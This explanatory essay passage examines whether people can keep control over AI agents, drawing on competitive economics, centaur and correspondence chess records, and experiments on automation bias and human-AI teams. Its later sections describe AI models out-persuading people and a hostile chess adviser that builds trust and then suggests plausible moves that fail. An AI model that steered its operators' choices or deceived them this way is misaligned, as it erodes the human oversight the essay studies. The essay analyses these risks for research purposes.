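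Kulveit and colleagues expect firms that keep strict human oversight to fall behind firms that hand over control to AI, perhaps until they can no longer compete. People will also invest less in skills that they expect AI to replace, which makes it harder to keep people in charge. Losing human control in one area then weakens it in others, because companies that profit from replacing people can use the money to influence laws and public opinion.

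On this view, operators could keep every high-level choice and still have little influence. Suppose the head of a firm decides each year whether to hand purchasing over to an AI system. If all her competitors have done so and refusing would bankrupt the firm, she still makes the choice, but only one option is viable. Every other firm may be in the same position, in which case humans would have very little control over the economy even though they make these decisions.

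*Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case* (2022), by Katja Grace for the research group AI Impacts, gives a reason to doubt this argument. If the earnings of AI systems go to their human owners, the systems have less chance to accumulate power. Kulveit and colleagues accept that people might live well for some time on capital income or redistribution, but they worry that owners will lose the ability to direct an economy that has become too fast and complex for them to follow.

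The argument is contested, and it describes mechanisms rather than a measured decline. *Why do we need social singularity* (2026) criticises it along with a similar scenario, noting that such accounts assume uninterrupted technological progress. That assumption matters because, if AI stalled at ten times human speed, a firm that kept only the high-level choices for humans would take about 20 per cent longer than its rival, and a modest subsidy or some loyal customers might make up for the delay.

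### People with equally good tools

Grace also doubts that AI agents will far outdo people using equally advanced machines that are not agents. An art-making agent would have been much faster than an artist in 2015, but perhaps hardly faster than an artist with an image generator in late 2022. Even if agents are better than people, she argues, a smaller gap puts less pressure on people to hand over control, so they lose it more slowly and can counter the loss more easily, for example by subsidising human involvement.

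She sees three possible advantages for agents. Developers may be unable to build some tools without producing an agent. An agent can fit every part of a job to the final goal. Using a tool is also clumsier than using one's own mind. Someone quick at mental arithmetic may buy cheaper groceries than someone who has to get out a calculator, but will not make much better large financial decisions, because getting out a calculator takes little time compared with making such a decision.

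Whether the delay is small depends on how long the rest of the work takes. A minute with a calculator hardly matters in a week of work, but if AI did the week's work in one minute, the minute with the calculator would double the total time. By Amdahl's law, the operator adds relatively little time only while *h* times *k* stays well below 1. Grace's reply is therefore convincing for large, infrequent decisions at present, but it gets weaker as AI gets faster.

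Grace concedes that agents would have substantial advantages in rapidly changing strategic situations, including trading and much of warfare. She also observes that competitive tasks leave a lot of room for improvement, because a performance's value depends on beating an opponent. A fork, by contrast, is already about as good as it can be. The pressure to drop operators should be weaker where a slightly better or faster result is worth little more.

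### Deciding while other work continues

An AI system can work on other jobs while its operator thinks. With *h* = 0.025 and *k* = 100, each job needs an hour of an operator's time and about 23 minutes of the AI's. Three operators handling different jobs could keep one system busy and finish about as many jobs per hour as the rival. At *k* = 1,000, keeping the system busy would take 26 operators.

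An organization can therefore make up for the lost output by paying more operators to work in parallel. A company that processes insurance claims might gladly do this, since the wages may be small compared with the value of the claims. But each job still takes over an hour from start to finish, so parallel work doesn't help a trader who has to be first or a ship's crew under missile attack.

Liang examined how this human effort grows, treating a task as *E* separate decisions, of which the AI cannot predict a fraction ν. People have to specify those, and they also check results, correct errors and divide up the work, which adds a further amount *c* per decision:

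human effort = (ν + *c*) × *E*

In this model, doubling the size of the task doubles the human effort. Better agents reduce the effort per decision, but total effort still grows in proportion to the task. In Liang's simulations, lowering the share of unpredictable decisions from 80 to 10 per cent cut the effort per decision from 1.99 to 0.38 units without changing this proportional growth. Splitting the work among teams can slow the growth in elapsed time to the square root of *E*, but not the growth in total human effort.

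Liang acknowledges that this proportionality follows almost directly from the assumptions, so the simulations illustrate the model rather than test it. The proportionality could fail if an AI learned during the task, or if one instruction settled many later decisions. The second exception matters here because choosing a goal is such an instruction. Liang expects these instructions to reduce the effort by a constant factor, possibly a large one.

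Adding more agents also brings diminishing returns. *Model-Native Computing Architecture* (2026) modifies Amdahl's law to include the effort agents use to coordinate with each other. If 80 per cent of a job can run in parallel, ten agents finish it 3.6 times as fast as one under the original law, but only 3.3 times as fast if a fifth of their effort goes into coordination. A rival without operators loses the same effort to coordination, which slightly reduces the advantage of dropping them.

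Operators can avoid much of the delay by making decisions before a job begins. *Integrating Artificial Intelligence into Weapon Systems* (Feldman, Dant and Massey, 2019) describes how the US Navy does this with Aegis, a combat system for warships. Before each deployment, a board of officers and senior enlisted crew reviews the mission and prepares packages of semi-automatic and fully automatic behaviour, which the captain can activate later. Even if the board's discussions take days, they don't delay the ship's fire.

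This works for targets and limits that people can specify in advance, but less well for deciding when to stop, which often depends on what happens during the job. Feldman and colleagues also warn that designers cannot foresee every situation. A package that suits a war may be disastrous during an exercise with allies, so someone still has to notice that the situation has changed.

### Who answers for mistakes

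Some buyers may prefer a slower service if a person is accountable for it. Grace argues that AI systems have a serious disadvantage as employees because people do not understand them well enough to know their values or predict their behaviour. Using one is therefore a risk even if it would behave well. Where trust matters and AI agents are not hugely better, she expects that employers will often choose people who use less goal-directed tools.

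Whether this keeps operators in place depends on how much a firm loses by dropping them. Suppose two firms share a market worth 100 million euros a year, and each earns 50 million while both keep their operators. A firm that drops them alone takes 80 million and leaves its rival 20 million, but it also loses an average of 10 million a year through accidents that an operator would have prevented. In millions of euros, the results are:

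| | Rival keeps operators | Rival drops them |
|---|---|---|
| Firm keeps operators | 50 | 20 |
| Firm drops them | 70 | 40 |

Each firm makes more money by dropping its operators, whatever its rival does, so both drop them and each ends up with 40 million instead of 50. If the accidents cost a firm more than 30 million a year, it would make more by keeping its operators, whatever its rival did. Customers who leave after an accident, insurers who refuse to pay and courts that award damages can all raise the cost to that level.

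Only losses that the firm itself bears have this effect. If the accidents cost 40 million but other people bear half of that, the firm pays 20 million and still gains by dropping its operators. Even bearing the full loss is not always enough. Trading firms lose their own money when a program fails, as Knight Capital did, and they still let programs trade without approval because speed is worth more to them than avoiding those losses.

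A demand for accountability can also lead a firm to keep a person who takes the blame but decides nothing. Sotala and Yampolskiy cite the observation that officials often follow procedures to the letter to avoid blame for mistakes. Following an AI system's every recommendation would protect them even better. Buyers' distrust of AI will fade if the system builds a good record, and Grace accepts that a large enough advantage could outweigh that distrust.

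### Agreements between rivals

The two firms in the example would each be 10 million euros better off if they could bind each other to keep their operators. For weapons, Feldman and colleagues consider full automation inevitable "barring regulation by treaty", which would be an agreement of this kind. They expect each success of AI to push the soldier further out of the loop, first into supervision and then into the role of a "killswitch operator" who watches a system that is always on.

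The argument starts from an analogy with hand-to-hand combat. Fighters assess each other, then strike by reflex, because stopping to think leaves an opening. Similarly, people might assess while machines strike, until machines assess the situation faster than people can follow. The argument assumes that opponents are free to act as fast as they can, which a treaty would change.

Even with an agreement, each side would be tempted to cheat. In the example, a firm gains 20 million by secretly dropping its operators, so a fine slightly above 20 million would deter it if inspectors caught every breach. If they caught only half, the fine would have to exceed 40 million. Armies are harder to inspect than firms. The same Aegis system can run semi-automatically or fully automatically, so inspectors could not tell from the equipment which mode a crew would choose in a war. Records of past decisions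 would help, but a side that kept its operators in peacetime could still drop them on the first day of fighting.

An agreement is easiest to keep early on, when few people see a need for it. At *k* = 10, a party whose human operators make only the high-level choices is about 1.2 times slower than one that breaks the agreement, and at *k* = 1,000 it is 26 times slower. Once the danger is obvious, each side has much more to gain by breaking the agreement, and firms that have already automated can afford to lobby against it.

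Branwen concedes that laws and the fear of rare disasters may slow or even stop the adoption of agents, though he thinks the pressure to adopt them will always exist. Sotala and Yampolskiy thought that AI which only answers questions could not solve the problem alone but could be a useful "stepping stone" towards systems that are safe to act freely. Delaying the operator's removal may be enough for an interim arrangement.

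## What games show about how long people keep a role

Chess with computer help is a well-documented activity in which people have already given up most of the decisions. Since 1998, some events have let players consult chess programs, called engines, during their games. Players call a team of one person and one or more engines a centaur. Each centaur decides how much to leave to the engines, so the record shows which decisions people kept, for how long, and whether keeping them won games.

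### Grandmasters with a program at hand

Garry Kasparov, then world champion, created the format and called it Advanced Chess. In June 1998 he played six games against Veselin Topalov in León, Spain. According to History of Information's *The First "Advanced" or "Freestyle" or "Centaur" Human & Computer Chess Event*, Kasparov used the program Fritz 5 and Topalov used ChessBase 7.0. Both could start an engine and look up past games in a large database.

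The Independent reported that the match ended 3–3 and that Kasparov then won a play-off of fast games without computers. A year later, Viswanathan Anand beat Anatoly Karpov 5–1 with help from the engine HIARCS. León kept the format for five years, though it had "a few fans and many critics", according to ChessBase's *A hand for Topalov*. One critic, Polhill (1998), wrote in the newspaper column *Chess* that the only decent chess came in the play-off, when the players had no time to use their laptops.

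The grandmasters still chose most of the moves at this stage, as *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* describes, and used the engine to catch tactical errors. The results at León cannot show how much the players themselves contributed, because both had similar help.

### Choosing between engines

Freestyle chess removed the remaining restrictions, so a team could include several people and run any programs on any computers. The PAL Group of Abu Dhabi sponsored eight tournaments between 2005 and 2008, on a server run by the German company ChessBase. According to *Centaurs of vibe coding*, a blog post that retells the story, two amateurs with three ordinary computers won the first one. They beat the chess supercomputer Hydra and teams of grandmasters with their own computers. Kasparov concluded that the winners were best at "coaching" their computers on what to examine and at combining the results.

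In Marginal Revolution's *Is the age of man-machine cooperation over in chess?* (2018), the economist Tyler Cowen described what people did when they teamed up with chess engines. They rarely replaced an engine's judgement with their own. They settled disagreements between engines, sometimes by siding with one and sometimes by giving the engines more time to examine a particular option. They knew, for example, that one engine was better in closed endgames and another in defence. Because they were deciding which engine to trust and how to use computing time, they had become more like operators than chess players.

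Suppose such a person chooses between two engines that each find the best move in 90 per cent of positions, and the engines' mistakes are independent. Exactly one engine is right in 18 per cent of positions, and a person who picks it more than half the time does better than following either engine alone. If one engine is instead right 98 per cent of the time and the other 80 per cent, the person has to pick correctly in more than 92 per cent of the positions where only one is right just to match the better engine. If both engines are right 99 per cent of the time, even a perfect judge adds less than one percentage point. The person's usefulness therefore depends on having several good engines with different weaknesses, and it shrinks as all of them improve.

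*The Freestyle Battle 2014* (Nickel, 2014) gives an organiser's view of the tournaments of 2005 to 2008. Nickel reports that the results favoured centaurs (humans playing with engines), but less so in open tournaments that announced pairings at short notice than in round-robin events, where centaurs could prepare for each opponent. Engines playing alone also drew many games, especially with the white pieces.

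### Measuring the quality of play

Kenneth Regan, a computer scientist, compared the moves themselves. In *Freestyle Chess Versus Computers Alone* (2013), he analysed the PAL tournaments with Stockfish 4, an engine released that August. He had 850 freestyle performances, each of at least 100 moves. For comparison he took 425 performances from international computer tournaments of the same years, and 424 from CEGT, a series of long matches between engines. He used three measures:

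- the percentage of moves that matched Stockfish's choice
- the average error per move, as judged by Stockfish
- the same error scaled to the position, because players make larger errors when one side is already ahead.

He left out positions in which one side led by the equivalent of more than three pawns.

Freestyle teams produced 85 of the 100 best performances on the first measure, compared with the roughly 50 expected if the two sides were equally strong. They produced slightly less than half on the two error measures. Regan attributed this shortfall to the CEGT matches, in which engines had lower errors than in any other computer event.

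Those engines also had more time, with 120 minutes for the first 40 moves, while a freestyle team had between 70 and 110 minutes, depending on the tournament. The shortfall may be due as much to the time limits as to the people. The lead in matching moves is also weaker evidence than it looks, because a team that compares several engines and plays the move most of them prefer will tend to agree with another engine, whether or not that move is best.

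Regan had his own reasons for caution. An earlier version of his study judged the games with the engine Rybka 3, but many freestyle teams had used Rybka, so he switched to Stockfish. When the games were played, Stockfish existed only as an ancestor called Glaurung. His analysis rarely took more than 20 seconds per move, far less time than the players had spent. He argued that it could still compare overall quality, much as a net can compare the density of particles that mostly slip through it. When he added engines from the five years after the last PAL tournament, freestyle teams still led in matching moves and came closer to parity in the other measures.

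Centaurs therefore probably played about as well as the best engines of 2005 to 2008, and perhaps better. The study cannot separate the people's contribution from that of their extra computers.

### The Freestyle Battle of 2014

Six years after the last PAL tournament, 30 invited players met online in a 29-round round robin with a prize fund of 20,000 dollars. Each player had 90 minutes per game plus 15 seconds per move. Before each round, players could choose to play as a centaur or to let an engine play automatically. Sixteen always played as centaurs, and only two let an engine play every round.

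After 18 rounds, centaurs and engines had met in 96 games. The centaurs had won 24, drawn 59 and lost 13, which put them ahead by 53.5 points to 42.5. Nickel's counts for each engine show where the lead came from:

| Engine playing alone | Games | Centaur wins | Draws | Centaur losses | Centaurs' share of points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stockfish | 48 | 14 | 26 | 8 | 56% |
| Cryptic | 30 | 4 | 22 | 4 | 50% |
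| Houdini 4 | 13 | 5 | 8 | 0 | 69% |
| Komodo | 5 | 1 | 3 | 1 | 50% |
| All | 96 | 24 | 59 | 13 | 56% |

Nearly all of the centaurs' lead came from games against Stockfish and Houdini, engines that anyone could use. The centaurs scored evenly against Cryptic, a private engine that two players from Abu Dhabi ran on unusually powerful computers.

The centaurs also had White, and so the first move, in 54 of the 96 games, and 20 of their 24 wins came in those games. They took 65 per cent of the points with White but only 44 per cent with Black. At those rates, they would have taken about 54 per cent of the points if both sides had played White equally often. Two equally strong sides would produce a lead that large by luck about one time in eight, so the result is suggestive but far from conclusive.

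Nickel concluded that the centaurs' advantage lay mainly in the opening and almost vanished if they gained nothing there. *Portrait of Alvin Alcala* shows how preparation could make the difference. Alcala, from the Philippines, used two desktop computers to tune his opening book, a file of prepared moves, by testing it in tournaments between engines. He could prepare for his game against Akhtar, an engine that ran automatically, because engines are predictable. He chose his opening with a particular opponent in mind, whereas an engine looks for the best move regardless of its opponent.

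The engines' owners had prepared opening books too, and had chosen the program and the computer, so the comparison measures what people added by intervening during the game. Nickel thought people could still help by managing time, directing the analysis, comparing engines and choosing between moves that the engines rated equally. But they also made operating mistakes, lost time entering moves by hand, and sometimes interrupted an analysis that would have found the right move.

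In a ninth-round game, Erdogan Günes, playing Black, had a winning queen check, but several engines rated both the check and the alternative as roughly a draw. Günes trusted them and chose the alternative, which led to an equal endgame. His opponent, William Fuller, had meanwhile seen from the engine Komodo that the check was strong. In later tests, Houdini took 80 minutes to rank the check higher, and Stockfish took three minutes. But when the tester entered the next few obvious moves by hand, Stockfish found the key rook sacrifice in about half a minute. A player who suspected a win could make the engine much more effective, but Günes missed it because he accepted the engines' first evaluations.

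The Week in Chess' *Intagrand wins the Freestyle Battle 2014* (2014) reports that Anson Williams of England, playing with a team of helpers, won with 20.5 points from 29 games, one point ahead of Alcala.

### When centaurs stopped being better

Gwern Branwen argues that from around 2007, centaurs increasingly lost because people made mistakes that the opposing engine could exploit, even ones as trivial as clicking on the wrong square. He said in 2018 that the centaur era in chess had lasted "barely a decade", in a comment that avturchin reposted in *Gwern about centaurs* (2018). The 2014 score seems inconsistent with his account.

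Branwen bases his date on a description of how games were lost, without a count of results. Nickel gives a count, but it comes from one unfinished tournament, and he had promoted freestyle chess since 2005. Regan's measures cover the years around 2007 and do not clearly favour either side. The evidence rules out a sudden collapse in 2007, but it does not show that centaurs were clearly stronger in 2014.

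Changes in the relative strength of chess engines explain part of the conflict. Nickel notes that Rybka dominated its rivals from 2007 to 2010, which made comparing engines less useful. By 2014, Stockfish, Houdini and Komodo were close in strength and had different weaknesses, so a person could again gain by comparing them. Branwen may be right that people's choices during the game had become a net loss by about 2007, but those choices may have regained some value a few years later.

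In 2018, when DeepMind's AlphaZero, which had learned chess by playing against itself, was far ahead, Cowen called human help "a loser right now". He thought people might become useful again once there were several such programs that disagreed. In Marginal Revolution's *“Centaur chess” is now run by computers* (2024), he reported that choosing between programs, as people had done in freestyle chess, did matter again, but that a program now made the choice. The researcher Tom Zahavy and his colleagues had combined up to ten versions of AlphaZero, each with a different strategy, and when one got stuck the system turned to another. The combination played better than AlphaZero alone.

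Branwen thought the centaur period in Go lasted a year at best. AlphaGo lost one game to Lee Sedol because it misjudged the position, and a top player working with it might have caught such errors. Branwen thought a human partner would only have weakened AlphaGo by the time it played Ke Jie. This estimate is not based on a series of centaur tournaments. If it is roughly right, people kept a useful role in chess about ten times as long as in Go, so neither game shows how long such a role lasts in general.

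He also thought the period when people remained useful in chess would have been shorter if researchers had kept working seriously on the game after Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat Kasparov in 1997. The effort put into improving the machines therefore affects how long people remain useful. Fields with large commercial rewards may move faster than chess did.

### Unlimited time to think

Speed explains some of the centaurs' difficulties in 2014, but not what happened in correspondence chess, where players have days to consider a move. The International Correspondence Chess Federation (ICCF) allows players to use engines, so a person can compare several programs and follow long lines of play before deciding.

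Draws have nevertheless replaced most wins. In the first world championship final, from 1950 to 1953, 26 per cent of games were drawn, according to figures from the correspondence league CCLA. The share first passed half in the sixteenth final, which began in 1999, and has stayed above 80 per cent since the twenty-sixth, which began in 2010. Champions have also won fewer games. ICCF's *World Championship 24 Final* shows a champion with six wins and ten draws, and its *World Championship 29 Final* shows one with three wins and 13 draws.

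| Final | Years | Draws | Winner's wins minus losses |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5th | 1965–1968 | 37% | 12 |
| 24th | 2009–2012 | 74% | 6 |
| 29th | 2015–2018 | 90% | 3 |
| 32nd | 2020–2022 | 88% | 2 |
| 33rd | 2022–2025 | 93% | 1, because an opponent died |

Jon Edwards, an American, won the 32nd final with only two wins. In *Artificial intelligence and correspondence chess* (2023), he credited "considerable fortune", since one of those wins came from a clerical error.

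A correspondence master's count in 200 Open Games' *080. Stockfish vs. Stockfish* (2023) makes the result look narrower still. It excludes the games of a competitor who withdrew and a game that another player resigned in a level position. Of the remaining 119 games, 116 were draws. Two of the three decisive games turned on one-move blunders, and in one of those an opponent gave Edwards a knight for nothing. Only one player in the final outplayed another. On this count, Edwards's other win must have come against the competitor who withdrew.

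The 33rd ICCF World Championship final ended in August 2025 with ten players sharing the title and no game won through play. *Report of the Title Tournament Commissioner* (Tani, 2025) records 126 draws and ten wins, all ten of which resulted from the sudden death of a former champion, Aleksandr Dronov. During the event, a participant in the forum thread *ICCF World Championship 33 Final*, started by Uski (2023), had predicted that any win would come from a player miscopying an engine's move.

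Only a few years earlier, Edwards could still win by research. In one game, the engines of the time favoured castling, which kept an extra pawn but led to an endgame his opponent could draw. Edwards had prepared a rook move that led to a winning endgame, too far ahead for those engines to find. In 2017 he beat the reigning Russian correspondence champion with a bishop move that appeared to lose a piece when an engine analysed it only briefly. He had the idea himself and used a computer to confirm it.

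He attributes the change to engines that evaluate positions with neural networks, databases of openings, and complete solutions for endgames with up to seven pieces. He thought people's main remaining hope was very slow manoeuvring in positions where the pawns are fixed, and he tried this against Sergey Osipov in the world final. He planned to lure a black pawn forward in several steps, but calculated that the next step would take more than 50 moves without a capture or a pawn move, and the rules let a player claim a draw after 50 such moves. He chose another route, and the game ended in a draw after 119 moves.

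The draws alone do not prove that people add nothing. Both players have engines, so equally good human contributions would cancel out. Chess also limits what better play can achieve, because a game without serious mistakes is probably a draw. A person might contribute more in work where the result can keep improving.

The master at 200 Open Games reports that when both sides use Stockfish, he has virtually no chance of beating a weak player as long as the opening is sound and Stockfish approves his opponent's moves. This is a more direct comparison, because the stronger player should win if the person matters. He drew both his games against a much lower-rated opponent in one season, which is a small sample but agrees with the finals. He estimates that a centaur is at best very slightly stronger than an engine alone, and only if the person is an expert who knows not to overrule the engine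 at critical moments.

He adds that people have a good deal of freedom in most positions to direct the game while the engine keeps it sound. Correspondence players thus still choose the style and direction of play, but these choices hardly affect who wins. That may be enough for a hobby, but an operator who is meant to prevent harm needs choices that change the outcome.

### Changing the rules

People have kept control over more than individual games, because they can change the rules of the contest. Edwards mentions a proposal for a new tie-break at the ICCF's 2023 congress. Uski's later *ICCF tries to value draws* includes a report of a trial event that starts from preset openings, as an engine championship does, to make draws less likely. The ICCF's *Report of the Rules Director* lists the idea of a separate division in which players may not use engines.

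The federation's members can ban engines because they have authority over the competition, regardless of how well they play. But a ban would be hard to enforce when everyone plays from home, so their authority over engine use depends on how well they can detect it.

### Choosing opponents by formula

Even the choice of opponent, which DeepMind's staff made for AlphaGo in Seoul, can pass to a program. AlphaStar, DeepMind's program for the strategy game StarCraft II, trained in a league made up of versions of itself and of other programs designed to expose its weaknesses. Vinyals and colleagues (2019) described how a formula selected many of its opponents. If the program wins a fraction *w* of its games against some opponent, that opponent receives the weight

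(1 − *w*)^*p*

and the chance of meeting it is its weight divided by the sum of all the weights. An opponent that the program always beats has a weight of zero. The number *p* sets how strongly training concentrates on the hardest opponents.

Suppose there are three opponents, against whom the program wins 90, 50 and 20 per cent of its games. With *p* = 2, their weights are 0.01, 0.25 and 0.64, which add up to 0.90. Dividing by that sum gives the last column:

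| Win rate against the opponent | Chance of selection, *p* = 0 | *p* = 1 | *p* = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 33% | 7% | 1% |
| 0.5 | 33% | 36% | 28% |
| 0.2 | 33% | 57% | 71% |

The formula is meant to make the program stronger, so it mostly avoids the weakest opponent, which a program designed only to win as many games as possible would not do. Designers who wanted close games could instead use the weight *w*(1 − *w*), which is largest when the win rate *w* is one half. The three opponents would then have an 18, 50 and 32 per cent chance of being selected.

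Programs can also choose opponents. In training, people could specify what they wanted from an opponent in a one-line formula, and the program could measure win rates by playing. A poor choice wasted some computing time. There were too many games for people to pick the opponents by hand, and they had little reason to try.

People still made the decision one level up. They wrote the formula, chose *p*, and could have changed either if training went badly. They also arranged AlphaStar's public matches against professional players, which served purposes that a win rate does not capture, such as testing the program fairly and convincing spectators of that fairness. People thus handed over a high-level choice when they found a good formula for that part of what they wanted, and kept the choice when they had none.

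### What chess leaves out

Edwards sees correspondence chess as an early warning and expects accountants, doctors, lawyers and taxi drivers to come under similar pressure within a decade. In the discussion that avturchin started, the commenter norswap objected that nobody can generalise so easily from games where options are limited and both players see everything. Branwen replied that Cowen and Kasparov had drawn general lessons from centaurs (teams of humans and computers) when those lessons were encouraging. This is a fair complaint about Cowen and Kasparov, but it does not answer norswap's objection.

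One difference is that chess has a fixed goal. The record therefore shows whether people help to achieve a given goal, but provides very little evidence of how well they would choose one. An operator who asks an agent to reorganise a hospital's appointments has to weigh waiting times against staff workloads and the needs of the sickest patients, and may change his mind when he sees the first plan.

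Chess also produces many clear results, so players could tell from their wins, draws and losses when a human partner had stopped helping. A bank that requires a person to approve loans can't measure that person's contribution as easily, because some bad loans take years to fail and the bank never learns whether the applicants it refused would have repaid. It could go a long time without finding out that it had kept an approver who made its decisions worse, or dismissed one who was still catching serious errors.

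Finally, even the worst move in chess loses only one game. If a centaur (a human playing with an engine) wins slightly fewer games than an engine alone, competitors have every reason to drop the human. The case for keeping an operator is strongest where one bad action could be disastrous, and chess results can't show whether an operator would help in those situations.

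## Experiments on how well people supervise AI

Operators at work seldom get feedback as clear as the result of a chess game, so the best evidence on how well people supervise AI comes from experiments.

### Taking over from a reliable machine

*Ironies of Automation* (1983), by the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge, argues, in Mitchell and colleagues' summary, that the more an automated system can do, the more its operator's skills and awareness decline. The machine handles the ordinary cases, so the operator gets little practice, but he still has to step in when something rare goes wrong. Suppose he oversees 20 tasks a day. If the machine fails once in 100 tasks, he takes over about once every five days. If it improves to one failure in 10,000, he takes over about once every 500 days, and by then he may have forgotten how to do the task.

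Mica Endsley and Esin Kiris (1995) gave people a navigation task with varying amounts of help from an expert system, a program that applies specialists' rules. When the program failed, people who had relied on it more took longer to decide what to do. They also had less situation awareness, meaning that they knew less about what was going on around them, than people who had kept more control. Endsley and Kiris attributed this mainly to the change from actively working on a problem to passively watching a machine solve it.

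Operators who make only the high-level choices are passive while the agent carries out the steps, so they would probably be poor at finishing its work by hand. Stopping the agent takes less skill, so it is safer to rely on operators to stop a task than to take it over.

Automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's suggestion even when it is wrong, can cause errors while the machine is still running. Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick (1999) gave students a simulated flight task, some with an automated aid that was usually right and some without one. When the aid failed to point out an event, students who had it were more likely to miss the event than students who didn't. They also followed the aid's wrong recommendations even when their other instruments, which were fully reliable, contradicted it.

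Designers can make it easier for a weaker partner to take over from an AI system by building the system to leave work in a state the partner can handle. *Designing Skill-Compatible AI* (Hamade, McIlroy-Young and colleagues, 2024) tested this in chess, using only programs. Each team paired a strong engine with Maia, a program that imitates weak human players. A coin toss before every move decided which of the two would play it, and they could not consult each other. One of the strong engines considered every possible result of the next two tosses before it moved. Its team took about two thirds of the points against a team that paired Maia with Leela, an open-source version of AlphaZero. Playing alone against Leela, the same engine took only 14 per cent.

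The strongest system was therefore not the best one for a weaker partner to take over from. However, the successful engine had an accurate model of its partner, Maia, and a human operator is harder to predict.

### Teams compared with the better partner

Michelle Vaccaro, Abdullah Almaatouq and Thomas Malone pooled 370 results from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023 in their meta-analysis, *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (2024). On average, teams of a person and an AI system did better than people alone but worse than whichever of the two partners was better alone.

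The teams tended to gain when the person was better at the task than the AI, and to lose when the AI was better. They also did worse at making decisions than at creating content.

As in the off-switch game, a competent person can make a good system worse, for instance by overruling too many of its correct answers. Suppose the system is right in 90 of 100 cases, and a reviewer corrects half of its ten mistakes but also overrules a tenth of its correct answers. Together they are right in 86 cases (81 + 5), four fewer than the system alone. To improve on the system while still catching five mistakes, the reviewer would have to overrule fewer than five correct answers.

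Most of those experiments used older kinds of AI. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, repeated the exercise for generative AI, which produces text, images or code. They measured differences with Hedges' *g*, which divides the gap between two average scores by the typical spread of the scores.

| | 2024 analysis | 2026 analysis |
|---|---|---|
| Results pooled | 370 | 1,955 |
| Team compared with the person alone (*g*) | +0.64 | +0.53 |
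| Team compared with the better of the two alone (*g*) | −0.23 | −0.35 |

If scores follow a normal distribution, +0.53 means an average team beats about 70 per cent of people working alone, and −0.35 means the average team beats about 36 per cent of the results the better partner achieves alone.

The second comparison matters more for deciding whether to keep a person involved, but it is based on much less evidence. Only 171 of the 1,955 results, from 54 experiments, included the AI working alone. Leaving out eight unusual experiments reduced the teams' shortfall from 0.35 to 0.20. The results also varied greatly between experiments, so the average is weak evidence about any particular job.

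AI agents found the studies and extracted the numbers, and the researchers checked only small samples of this work. A second agent, built on another company's model, agreed with 90 per cent of the initial decisions about which papers to consider and 83 per cent of the final ones. Vaccaro and colleagues also included only peer-reviewed papers. Since publication takes time, many of the experiments probably used models that are now outdated. Newer models are likely to perform better on their own, which would make it harder for a person to improve the results.

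Teams did better when the person and the AI handled different parts of a task, which favours leaving only the high-level choices to people. An operator who picks the goal while the system works out the steps divides the work this way, whereas one who approves every step checks work the system has already done. But this is only an association. The experiments that divided the work may have differed in other ways, and the researchers made many such comparisons without correcting for the chance that some would look significant by luck.

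Like the chess record, these experiments do not test how well people choose goals. To be included, an experiment had to measure performance with a number, so the researchers had already decided what counted as doing well. Participants also typically judge or produce one piece of work at a time, whereas an agent's operator has to follow a long series of connected actions.

### Persuading the person who chooses

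An operator who chooses the system's goal can still lose influence over that choice if the system changes his mind. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments, with 18,978 conversations in all, that compared how well AI and skilled people change minds.

In the first three experiments, participants rated their agreement with a position on British policy from 0 to 100. They then exchanged text messages with a person or an AI model arguing for that position, usually for about 14 minutes, and rated it again. The researchers did not tell them which kind of partner they had. A control group chatted with an AI about something unrelated to politics.

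The human persuaders included 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions. The debaters chose the issues, spent about eight paid hours on research and competed for prizes of up to £1,000, so they had good reason to try hard. Afterwards, 43 of them returned for two four-hour coaching sessions, where they practised against the AI that had beaten them and looked up what it would have written at any point in their old conversations.

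| Human persuaders | Change in agreement (points) | AI's lead over them (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Randomly chosen online workers | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Top performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |

Among participants who initially opposed the position, 48 per cent supported it after talking to an AI, compared with 24 to 34 per cent after talking to a human, depending on the group of persuaders.

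In the fourth experiment, participants received a £1 bonus and could give any part of it to the charity Save the Children. Those who had talked to an AI gave 21 pence more on average than the control group. Those who had talked to canvassers from a firm that used to raise money for the charity gave about 7 pence more than the control group.

The AI's advantage seems to come from how much it can write. Its replies averaged 294 words and arrived almost at once, while the debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54 words. When the researchers limited the AI to roughly the debaters' length and speed, its lead over the coached debaters disappeared. The limits also cut its checkable claims per conversation from about 37 to 12. Across all groups, the total number of claims predicted persuasion better than the number of accurate claims did, and participants mostly could not tell which claims were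 false.

Operators could apply the same limits to the recommendations they receive. This would reduce the system's influence to that of a well-coached debater, which is still nearly ten points, and make the system somewhat slower.

When Hackenburg and colleagues contacted participants again five to ten months later, the AI's effect had faded from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders no longer had a detectable effect. This fading would not protect an operator who approves a goal right after reading the case for it. Making him wait a few days might help, but the researchers measured nothing between the end of the conversation and the follow-up, so they cannot say how long he should wait.

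The participants were paid survey-takers with little at stake, while an operator knows his own project and can check what the system tells him. The AI's lead over human persuaders was somewhat smaller among people who already knew more about the issue (5.4 points against 7.0). The researchers had also instructed the models to persuade, so the experiments show that a system could steer many people's choices, but not that systems in use try to steer their operators.

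### An adviser who may want the player to lose

*Chess as a Testing Grounds for the Oracle Approach to AI Safety* (Miller, Yampolskiy and colleagues, 2020) proposed a test for a harder case, in which the person does not know whether the system is meant to help him. A chess player receives advice from a far stronger program. The program is designed to make him either win or lose, and he knows only the probability of each.

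A hostile adviser has to suggest moves that look good and fail later, because an obvious blunder would expose it. A friendly adviser's best moves may look strange to a weaker player, and a hostile adviser can copy anything the friendly one does to win trust.

The researchers would first train programs for all the roles, including the player's, and bring in people later. The player would choose a move before seeing the advice, then keep it or switch to one that the adviser suggests. This would show when advice changes a decision, and how high the chance of a friendly adviser must be for the advice to be worth considering. A threshold of 40 per cent would be worse than one of 20 per cent, because people would need more assurance about a system before they could use it at all.

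Miller and colleagues use a game of doors to explain why a good record may not settle whether an adviser can be trusted. A player opens two of many doors in turn, and the adviser suggests a door each time. One door hides a great prize, another hides a small prize, and the rest hide nothing. A friendly adviser points to the great prize first, but a hostile one would not, because nothing it could do at the second door would make up for giving that prize away. A player who finds the great prize behind the first door can therefore trust the second suggestion.

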